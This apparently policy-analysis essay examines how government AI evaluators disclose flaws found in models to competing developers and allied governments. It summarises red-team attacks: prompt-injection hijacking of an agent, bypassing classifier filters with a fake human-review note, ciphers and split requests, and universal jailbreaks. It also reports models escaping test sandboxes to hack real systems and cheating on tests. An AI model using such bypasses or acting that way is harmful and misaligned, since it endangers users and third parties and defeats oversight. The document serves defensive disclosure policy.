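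A server can keep running the old code after its owner installs the update, until someone restarts the process, so a count of installed updates may overstate how many sites are safe. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. The early leak therefore did less damage than many had feared, perhaps partly because website owners took drastic precautions.

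### Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first and had withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said that newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

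A few days earlier, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to the newer standards. Britain's NCSC, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

No single vendor could have fixed these weaknesses, because an algorithm may be part of thousands of products. The companies and agencies could still give useful advice without naming the algorithm, since the remedy was to adopt the newer standards. Giving useful advice this way is often impossible with other flaws, such as the weakness in the unnamed chatbot that produced an anthrax recipe.

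Partial secrecy is also hard to maintain. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a report that one standard used in online finance was safe. Banks benefit from that reassurance, but each algorithm ruled out also narrows attackers' search. If two companies made these discoveries separately, a third could too.

Replacing cryptography takes much longer than an ordinary disclosure deadline allows. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, planned to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would have expired on 5 March.

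### When a government would rather keep a flaw

A government that learns of a flaw can tell the vendor, or keep it secret and use it for spying and cyberattacks. The US decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency sends a secretariat at the NSA any flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, along with a proposal to disclose or withhold it. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they can't resolve an objection, a board from across government decides, by majority vote if necessary.

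The board weighs the danger to people who use the product against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. It also considers harm to American companies and relations with allies. If it keeps a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

Keeping a flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers obtained and published the agency's code for exploiting it. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware used that code to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital and other health trusts.

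US intelligence officials later reported that agencies had disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 financial year. Ten of these had been reviewed in an earlier year, which suggests that the annual reviews sometimes change decisions. The officials didn't publish how many flaws agencies kept secret.

The same conflict could arise for CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, a member of the board, and works with national-security agencies. A summary by the law firm Burges Salmon describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can carry out tasks for a user. In certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. An intelligence agency might well have wanted that ability. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day. This is one encouraging case, but the public would not have learned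 of any flaw that CAISI kept secret.

An agency usually has less reason to keep secret a way past a chatbot's safeguards than a software flaw, because it can ask an American company for a version without the safeguards. The attack would be more useful against a foreign developer's model. Suppose CAISI found an attack that worked on both American and Chinese models. Warning the American companies would protect their users, but the fix might alert the Chinese developer. An agency using the attack on the Chinese model would have a reason to oppose any warning. Dangerous capabilities create a related conflict, because officials may want to use a model's hacking skill before rivals learn that it exists.

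The equities process may not cover these decisions. Its charter excludes some misuse of a product's normal features, and a lawyer could argue that a cleverly worded request to a chatbot is such misuse. Partner agreements can also restrict what the board decides, so the terms on which CAISI gets a model may exempt a finding from the full review.

Britain has a similar process, which its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, described publicly in 2018. GCHQ starts from the position that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chairs the committee that oversees difficult cases. The NCSC works closely with the UK institute, so the institute has access to excellent advice but also works with colleagues who have an interest in some flaws staying unfixed.

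CAISI and the UK institute have a practical reason to resist pressure to keep flaws secret. Developers give them models voluntarily, and would have good reason to stop if they suspected that testers were passing flaws to intelligence agencies instead of reporting them. The two evaluators could reduce that suspicion by publicly promising to tell developers about any flaw they find in a model received under a testing agreement.

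### How well the analogy fits AI

Safeguard weaknesses fit software disclosure practice best because they are the closest to ordinary software bugs, though developers can often repair them much faster. CERT/CC observes that a vendor that runs its own product can deploy a fix without the public knowing. Most people use frontier models through services the developer runs, so they have nothing to install. Project Zero's extra 30 days for users to update would therefore serve little purpose, and 90 days is generous for a flaw that a company might block in a day.

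A jailbreak may be text that anyone can paste into a chatbot, so Project Zero's argument about software flaws, that attackers would need to do substantial further work, doesn't apply. An evaluator shouldn't publish a working jailbreak just because a deadline has passed.

The other difference is that blocking one jailbreak may leave many similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite research that combined simple, publicly known techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. With that many available, fixing one barely slows an attacker down. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because the repairs require long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.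 Reporting individual jailbreaks is much more useful if they are right. A tester can help by trying variations after each fix to see whether it blocks similar jailbreaks.

A dangerous capability often has no patch and may not even count as a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope. Finding weaknesses is within the intended purpose of a model sold for security work. The people who would have to defend against such a capability are the ones who most need the warning.

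The time for preparing defences runs out when other models catch up. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, CAISI judged the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks. The UK institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for recent open models. A 90-day embargo would therefore use up between three-eighths and three-quarters of the preparation time.

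A fixed publication date suits a bad propensity better than one that depends on a repair. The repair may be a new model, and the developer can't easily show that it has worked, because rare behaviour takes hundreds of runs to rule out and a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. An evaluator that waited for a confirmed fix might never publish. It also has less reason to keep the finding secret, since knowing that a model sometimes cheats does little to help an attacker.

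Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Incidents involving AI models resemble these flaws, but even seven days is far too long if a model has just sent someone a malicious file.

The case for an embargo is weaker when a model's weights are open, because downloaded copies may never get a fix and anyone can retrain them to remove their safeguards. An embargo still gives companies that host the model time to add their own filters, but it won't protect against someone who runs an old copy at home.

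FIRST treats a product still in development as having no affected users, so a flaw in it needs no public warning. For an unreleased model, the launch date then becomes the deadline for a fix. The developer chooses that date and can move it, whereas Project Zero sets its own deadlines and holds vendors to them. An evaluator therefore has to rely on the developer to delay the launch if the problem is serious.

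FIRST makes an exception when a similar product may have the same flaw. If a competitor's model is already on sale, its users are at risk now, so the evaluator shouldn't make them wait for the first company's launch.

### Proposals for AI flaw reports

Many AI companies have not yet adopted even the basics of software disclosure. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI companies offered no way to report a flaw, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

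In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025, the UK institute and the NCSC jointly proposed adapting software practice to safeguards through programmes that invite outsiders to report ways past them, with or without a reward. They said developers should first build mature security processes and deal with known weaknesses, or they may be unable to handle the reports. The two agencies also wanted programmes to have a clear scope and reports to be easy to track and reproduce.

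This is sensible advice for a single company, but the agencies had no answer yet for attacks that work on several companies' models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists how to handle such attacks among the questions on which the agencies encouraged further research.

Existing reward programmes can make it harder to handle flaws found in several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic require an NDA from people who submit jailbreaks involving biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and that it isn't clear whether participants may warn other affected companies. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much better because it requires no NDA and explicitly allows researchers to tell other vendors. Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended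 access to the model over its cyber capabilities, so outside pressure probably helped.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks by a common standard and tell all affected developers and relevant governments at the same time. Developers would then have a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. A clearing house could have recorded the lack of a substantive reply and published each company's response times, though it couldn't have forced xAI to act.

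In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built part of such a system. They compared 12 ways to report AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same weakness could plausibly affect both. The forms also ranged from seven fields to 53, so a researcher warning five companies might have to describe one flaw in five different ways.

Their free reporting tool produces one report in a standard, machine-readable format with six required fields. The reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and the tool adjusts the remaining questions to match. The reporter can download the report or send it to any combination of developers, security agencies and incident databases. The tool doesn't store reports by default, which reduces the risk of creating a central collection that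 attackers could steal.

Longpre and colleagues developed the common format with feedback from 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The format would be useful to a government evaluator, but the evaluator would still need to remove each developer's confidential details before sending one report to several developers.

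Syed and Khan propose a safeguard against sending the wrong message to the wrong people. A human approves one exact message for a named audience, based on a particular version of the evidence, and the approval lapses if anyone changes the message, the recipients or the evidence. Their proposal requires less evidence for a private report than for a public one, and allows an emergency notice to go out early with fewer details.

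In a trial, their software accepted all 25 valid requests and rejected all 650 invalid ones. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, so the trial shows that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would work in a real emergency. The principle is still good for evaluators, because a report that is safe to send to one developer may contain another's secrets.

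## Telling competing developers: who hears what, and when

CAISI and the UK institute have often reported weaknesses to individual developers. A finding in several companies' models is harder to report, because the evaluator must also decide whom to tell first, what to tell each company about the others and how much of the test to share.

### The 2025 reports to OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that its testers initially thought were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. Early access to the product had helped CAISI understand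 its design, but the testers attacked the version already on sale. Real users were therefore at risk until OpenAI repaired the flaws, which it did within one business day.

The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about its protections against biological misuse. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, change how it enforced its policies, or retrain its filters. OpenAI had given the testers two advantages that real attackers don't have. It let them read the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. By the end of the testing, anyone developing a universal jailbreak would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished.

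Both evaluators also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that look for misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several ways they got past the filters, including adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text, using ciphers, and splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. Anthropic had given the testers versions of its models with protection ranging from none to full, and live scores from the filters, so they could see how close each attempt came to getting through.

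Access before release isn't guaranteed. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK institute, eWeek pointed out that the institute had missed the time when the company could still change its safeguards before launch.

The one business day OpenAI took is the only repair time that either company published for these reports. Townsend reported in SecurityWeek that OpenAI also fixed another agent flaw quickly, by 8 June 2026, after the security company Zenity disclosed it on 4 June. But a redesign like Anthropic's must take longer than a patch, so an evaluator shouldn't promise one company that its competitors will finish their fixes in a day.

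OpenAI and Anthropic published first, on 12 September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed their posts the same day in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and referred readers to them for the findings. CAISI did the same 13 days later in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Letting the developer publish first is reasonable when only one is involved, since it knows when the fix is ready, but it works badly for a shared finding because each company writes only about itself. OpenAI gave a success rate for CAISI's attack, but Anthropic gave none for the attacks on its filters. Neither the companies nor the evaluators said whether an attack on one company's safeguards had also worked on the other's.

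Some of the attacks probably wouldn't have worked on other developers' models, because the testers had tailored them to Anthropic's defences. But any developer could have tested its own filters against the false note about human review in an afternoon, if somebody had told it to.

### How one company's disclosure helped another

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a security incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had caused it during a test of their hacking skills, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

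Anthropic responded by searching its own tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed off. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which it announced on 30 July. They involved only six runs, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, so nobody was likely to find them by chance.

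The earliest incidents dated from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes all three:

- Opus 4.7 broke into a real website that shared its name with the fictional company it was supposed to attack.
- Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised that the system had nothing to do with the test.

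Anthropic contacted the affected organisations, and two said they hadn't noticed anything, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the time. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these organisations might never have learned that an AI model had been inside their systems.

OpenAI probably benefited too. Anthropic carried out its review with Irregular, the contractor that had run the tests. Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar break-in on 29 July, the day before Anthropic's announcement. The timing suggests that Anthropic's review helped uncover it. If so, disclosing one incident led OpenAI to learn of another within eight days.

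OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic even though the two companies' incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's models had a connection that was left open by accident. Anthropic needed to know what kind of event to look for, and one paragraph was enough to describe it. Technical details of the flaw would have been of little use.

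Other people in the industry did want the details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported their frustration three days after the disclosure, when OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. That report, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, came out on 26 August and set out plans to restrict network access and strengthen monitoring, which other developers could copy. But if OpenAI had said nothing until the report was ready, Anthropic would have started its search five weeks later than it did. An evaluator should send a short warning first and the explanation afterwards.

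But a warning doesn't always work. The UK institute's agents began attacking outsiders on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, in a test with internet access deliberately switched on. The institute could have read the same news as Anthropic. It might have reacted sooner to a specific request, such as to pause every test with internet access until someone could watch it live.

OpenAI's warning was also public, which put pressure on every other developer to check its own tests. A private notice creates less pressure, so an evaluator that sends one should ask for a reply by a set date and follow up if none arrives.

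### Everyone at once or the worst affected first

Telling every affected developer at once is the fairest approach, and it makes an embargo easier to run because the embargo period starts on the same day for everyone. It also prevents the first company's fix from revealing the flaw to attackers before its competitors know about it. However, the evaluator can't warn anyone until it has confirmed the problem in every model, so one slow test can delay all the warnings. Telling everyone at once also increases the risk of a leak, because more people know about the flaw from the first day.

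The alternative is to tell the company whose users are in most danger first. This is clearly right if attackers are already exploiting its product. Otherwise it is hard to defend, because the evaluator has to judge who is worst affected and may be wrong. The company that hears first also gets a commercial advantage, because it could finish its repair and then advertise its product as safe against an attack its competitors have only just heard of.

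*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public hacking contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with the two evaluators and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from nine companies while hiding the attack from the user. They succeeded at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

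The researchers then tried successful attacks on the other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that successful attacks on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. If an evaluator finds an attack that works on the most robust model, it should assume the others are exposed and warn their developers without waiting for full tests. An attack on a weak model is much poorer evidence that the others are exposed, so it makes sense to test them before warning their developers. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are.

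For most shared findings, the evaluator should tell all the developers whose models are confirmed to be affected on the same day. If one company's users are under attack, the evaluator should tell that company immediately and the others within a day or so, even if it hasn't finished testing their models.

### Whether to name the other companies

Companies that know who else has the flaw can compare repairs and agree when to publish. They are also less likely to reveal each other's flaws by accident. But naming a company tells its competitors about the flaw before its customers know. A competitor's salesperson could hint at it to a customer, or an engineer could try the attack.

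Leaving out the companies' names protects their confidentiality but slows joint work. The protection is also weak, because a developer can test the public products of the few likely companies to try to identify those affected.

A better approach is for the evaluator to withhold the developers' names at first, tell each one that others are affected, and ask whether it would agree to an introduction. If all of them agree, their engineers can talk directly. If one refuses, the evaluator can pass technical questions between them with identifying details removed. The evaluator should ask developers about introductions before testing starts, since a company that has just learned of an embarrassing flaw is likely to refuse.

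The evaluator should also avoid ranking the companies in a private notice. Each company needs to know how often the attack worked on its own model, but not that a competitor did worse, which is the information most likely to leak.

### The test itself or only the result

A developer with the full test can reproduce the problem and check its repair. It can also look for the underlying cause, as Anthropic did when it redesigned its safeguards. But the test may work just as well on a competitor's product, and any copy could leak. The developer might also train its model on the test.

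Sending a developer only the result, without an example of the failure, is much safer, but it also makes the result much easier to ignore. A developer that can't reproduce a failure may reasonably doubt that it happened. For a safeguard weakness in a product on sale, a result without an example is close to useless.

The sharing arrangement in Gray Swan's contest was a good compromise. Each partner company received the successful attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while CAISI and the UK institute received everything. The public got the software for running the tests without most of the attack texts, and outsiders could ask for an evaluation on the full set of attacks. Every partner could therefore study its own models' failures without receiving a ready-made way to attack a competitor's closed model.

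The arrangement had weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, after checking that they hadn't worked on any closed model. This protected the closed models' users but not Qwen's. The researchers named OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, but not Google, as collaborators on the contest's design, and it is unclear whether Google received the attacks on Gemini, the worst-performing model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Google DeepMind among the partners, along with further rounds of the contest up to August 2026. New rounds also reduce the problem of developers training on the test, because participants keep inventing attacks that no model has seen.

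A government evaluator could copy most of this. It would give each developer the examples that work on its own model and hold back some variations to check whether the fix blocks more than the examples it shared. When the finding is a tendency to behave badly, secrecy matters less, and the evaluator can usually share the whole scenario with everyone. It would only need to write new scenarios for its next test.

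### Developers whose models passed or were never tested

Anthropic's search strongly supports warning developers whose models the evaluator hasn't tested. Nobody outside Anthropic had evidence that it had a problem, but a general description was enough for the company to find one. A developer with no problem would spend a few days searching if it received the same message.

The main objection to warning developers with no confirmed flaw is that they might leak the details. They have less reason to keep quiet, and some may have no agreement with the evaluator. The warning should therefore describe what to look for and leave out the working example. It can also go out slightly later, once the most exposed product has been fixed.

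Evaluators should also tell developers about the behaviour when their models passed, because passing a few runs proves little. Those developers' engineers may know why the model passed, which could help everyone else. A company could use the news in its advertising, but an evaluator can reduce this risk by stating how many attempts the model passed and by making it a condition of testing that nobody uses a private result for marketing.

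The only developers an evaluator shouldn't warn in advance are those it has good reason to think would use the attack. Such cases should be rare. A company's nationality isn't a good enough reason, because people all over the world use Chinese open-weight models and would also be harmed by the flaw.

### Trade secrets and share prices

An evaluator can avoid many confidentiality problems by running its own tests on each model. If it finds an attack on one company's model and reproduces it on a second company's public product, it can send the second company a report based only on that company's model, without mentioning the first company. If the attack depends on the first company's secrets, the evaluator needs that company's permission or another attack that reveals the same weakness without using those secrets.

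A serious finding could also move a company's share price, and everyone who receives it early could be tempted to trade on it. Google's parent company, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are all publicly traded, and two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to go public in 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit seeking US government records on AI.

The evaluator should record who knew about the finding and when, forbid its staff to trade in the companies concerned, and remind recipients of the law on insider trading. It should also publish outside market hours where it can. A company preparing to sell shares may have to tell investors about a serious problem it knows of, so it may not be able to promise complete silence. The evaluator should ask about this before agreeing an embargo, because the company might otherwise disclose the finding in its prospectus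 before the embargo ends.

### Competition law

US antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or agree to restrict what they produce. Sharing sensitive commercial information can also break the law if it weakens competition. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case could deter companies from useful safety work, even if that fear turned out to be baseless. The US authorities added to the problem in 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

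A government evaluator can warn three companies about a flaw without creating an agreement between them. The risk of an illegal agreement grows if the evaluator passes their plans between them, because competitors can make such an agreement through a go-between. If the evaluator wants launches delayed, it should ask each company separately and not tell one what another has decided. Technical facts about the flaw and its repair are much safer to pass on than launch dates, prices or customer lists.

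Companies have recent reason to be nervous about safety talks with competitors. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman's view seems right for a factual warning about a flaw, but Amodei's caution makes more sense for a joint decision to postpone launches, which is much closer to what the lawsuit alleges.

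The companies already have one channel of their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an information-sharing agreement between its members in March 2025. Felstead listed the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works, so it is hard to tell whether a company would use the agreement to report a weakness in its own model.

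Defences may be easier to share this way than flaws. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share the approach with the Forum so that other developers could build their own filters. This did not require any company to admit to a weakness. An evaluator could send the Forum general warnings, but it would still need to directly contact non-members, which in 2025 included xAI and the Chinese companies behind many popular open-weight models.

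### The 2015 sharing law and GOLD EAGLE

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share information about cyber threats and defences in the way the law prescribes. An attack that hijacks an agent to steal files fits the law fairly well, because it defeats a computer system's security. A jailbreak that produces an anthrax recipe fits poorly, and so does a model's tendency to cheat on tests. Because the protection covers companies and not CAISI, it matters mostly for what developers tell each other after CAISI has warned them.

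These protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, before Congress extended them to 30 September 2026. A temporary funding law then moved the date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want them to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) described the result as a deadlock.

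In early December 2026 the protections therefore had only days left. If they lapse, an evaluator can still warn developers, but the developers' lawyers may tell them to say less to each other. An embargo that spans the deadline should state what companies may share before and after it.

The law is relevant to GOLD EAGLE, a US government clearing house for software flaws that the White House launched on 14 July 2026. AI models now find so many flaws that software makers can struggle to sort through the reports. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* that GOLD EAGLE checks reports, removes duplicates and sends the valid ones to the companies that can fix the flaws, through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency manage GOLD EAGLE.

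Taking part in GOLD EAGLE is voluntary. The programme coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). SC Media expected Anthropic to participate, but the White House named no companies at the launch and published no terms. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 law's protections. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government had oversold the programme, though they thought it could help organisations decide what to fix first.

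GOLD EAGLE's main limitation for an AI evaluator is that it handles flaws that AI finds in software, while most shared findings are flaws in the AI itself. CAISI could plausibly have sent it the two ChatGPT Agent flaws, which were partly ordinary software bugs. If two companies' new models can both break into a widely used program, GOLD EAGLE could also help the program's makers repair it before the models go on sale. But Protect Democracy pointed out that nobody outside knows whether it accepts reports of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on it for those without asking.

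### An illustrative timetable for three developers

This timetable is an invented example, not any evaluator's policy. An evaluator discovers that text hidden in an email can make AI agents forward the user's private files. The attack works on models from three developers:

- Developer A runs a closed model that millions of people already use.
- Developer B plans to launch a closed model on day 10.
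- Developer C has published its model's weights, and several other companies host copies.

Nobody has seen a real attack, and all three developers have agreed in advance to receive this kind of notice.

| Day | Evaluator | Developer A (deployed) | Developer B (about to launch) | Developer C (open weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confirms the attack on all three models and writes a separate notice for each | | | |
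| 1 | Sends the three notices within the same hour, each with a working example for that developer's model only | Confirms the problem and starts on a filter | Confirms the problem and adds the repair to its launch conditions | Confirms the problem and lists the companies that host its model |
| 2 | Tries variations on A's filter | Switches on the filter | Starts on a repair | Writes a filter for hosting companies |
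| 3 | Warns developers it hasn't tested, and any that passed, without a working example | Blocks the variations that got through | Continues the repair | Sends the filter to hosting companies under embargo |
| 7 | Retests B's model | Watches for attempted attacks | Supplies the repaired version | Starts testing new weights |
| 8 | Gives B the result | | Decides whether to launch on time, delay, or launch without email access | |
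| 10 | | | Launches if the repair held up | |
| 14 | Publishes a short notice without a working example | May discuss its own repair | May discuss its own repair | Releases new weights and asks users to replace old copies |

A's speed is realistic, given how quickly OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws. Day 14 is a guess, because there is little public evidence about how quickly an open-weight developer can retrain a model and get hosting companies to switch. The date depends on C because C can't keep its repair secret. Once it releases the new weights, anyone can compare them with the old ones and work out what changed, so A and B need working repairs by then.

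A may resent having to wait 12 days before it can mention its filter, but the wait protects C's users, and A would want the same protection for its own users if its model took longer to fix. B knows that other developers' models have the flaw, and may be tempted to launch on day 10 and boast about how well its agent handles suspicious emails. All three should therefore agree on day 1 not to make marketing claims about this kind of attack before day 14.

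The evaluator warns the untested developers on day 3, after A's filter has blocked some variations. Warning them on day 1 would help their users sooner but would put A's millions of users at greater risk from a leak. If A had only a few customers and the untested developers had many, the evaluator should warn everyone on day 1.

If somebody starts using the attack, the evaluator should tell all the developers and the public that day, and advise users to disconnect their agents from email. It needn't explain how the attack works. Users of C's old weights should get the same advice on day 14 even if nobody has used the attack, because many of them will never install the new weights.

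If C doesn't reply, the evaluator should contact the main hosting companies itself on day 3, since they can add a filter without C's help. It shouldn't postpone the public notice to wait for C. If B's model fails its retest, the evaluator can urge B to delay the launch or leave out email access, but under a voluntary agreement B can still launch.

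## Sharing findings between governments

People in many countries use the same AI models, but often only one or two governments have tested a model before its release. Other governments rely on what those governments tell them. A government tester that wants to warn an ally may need consent from the company whose model it tested, and sometimes from another government that supplied part of the information.

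### Whose consent an evaluator needs

Consent is simplest when the evaluator developed the test and ran it on a product anyone can buy. Findings from tests of unreleased models are harder to share because the developer supplied the model under a promise of confidentiality.

The British and American governments allowed for such promises when they signed a memorandum of understanding between their institutes on 1 April 2024. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), states that the institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", but only in accordance with national laws and contracts. A contract with a developer therefore takes priority over the memorandum. If OpenAI had agreed to let the UK institute share a result only with British agencies, the memorandum wouldn't entitle CAISI to see it.

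A developer's consent may also cover only one recipient. Suppose CAISI finds the same flaw in three companies' unreleased models, and all three let it tell the UK institute. If Australia then asks the UK institute for the details, the institute may need new permission from CAISI and each of the three companies. Intelligence agencies call this originator control, meaning that whoever supplied the information decides who else may have it. Governments would share much less without this rule, but it slows sharing in an emergency.

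Australia and Canada chose a looser rule in March 2026 in their *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). Each country is expected to keep the other's information confidential, but if it intends to pass the information on, it need only "seek to provide reasonable notice" and tell the new recipient that the information is confidential. The country that supplied the information has no explicit veto, and neither government has to tell the company whose model is involved. A developer should know this before it agrees to let either country share results with the other.

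The Australian and Canadian rule doesn't cover information that a country can show it obtained independently. If Canada tells Australia about an attack and Australia then confirms that it works, this exception doesn't apply, because Australia didn't discover the attack independently. An institute should therefore keep dated records of its own tests to prove what it knew before a partner contacted it.

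The table gives a general guide to who has to agree. Individual contracts may differ.

| What the evaluator wants to share | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| A test it developed without company secrets | Nobody else |
| A result from a product on public sale | Nobody else, unless the test relied on the developer's confidential information |
| A result from an unreleased model | The developer, unless its contract already permits sharing with that government |
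| A finding that another government supplied | That government, and possibly the developer |
| Classified material | The government that classified it |

An evaluator can avoid most of the delay by asking for consent before testing begins. Its contract with the developer could state which allied institutes may see results and how much each may see. The contract should also let the evaluator warn an ally immediately if people are in danger, as long as it tells the developer at the same time.

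### What governments have agreed to share

Most agreements between institutes are about methods. Britain and the US planned to develop a shared approach to evaluation, run at least one joint test of a publicly available model, and explore exchanging staff.

It is unclear how much of the 2024 memorandum still applies. The summary gives no end date, and the two institutes were still testing the same companies' safeguards in 2025. But the memorandum evidently didn't guarantee Britain equal treatment. NIST left the UK institute out of its May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements, and in September the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute.

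Britain and Australia signed their own memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. According to the Australian department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), they aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks, exchange best practices for testing, and do joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* adds that the institutes will share research findings. Those findings could include a dangerous result, but neither account contains a promise to report one.

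The British and German governments promised less later that year in their *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce. They agreed to share best practice on evaluation, align their research priorities and exchange expertise. The German minister, Wildberger, said the cooperation reflects the powers of the EU AI Office.

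| Agreement | Methods | Results | Incident notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US (2024) | Shared approach to evaluation | Joint testing and broad information sharing, subject to contracts | Not mentioned in the summary |
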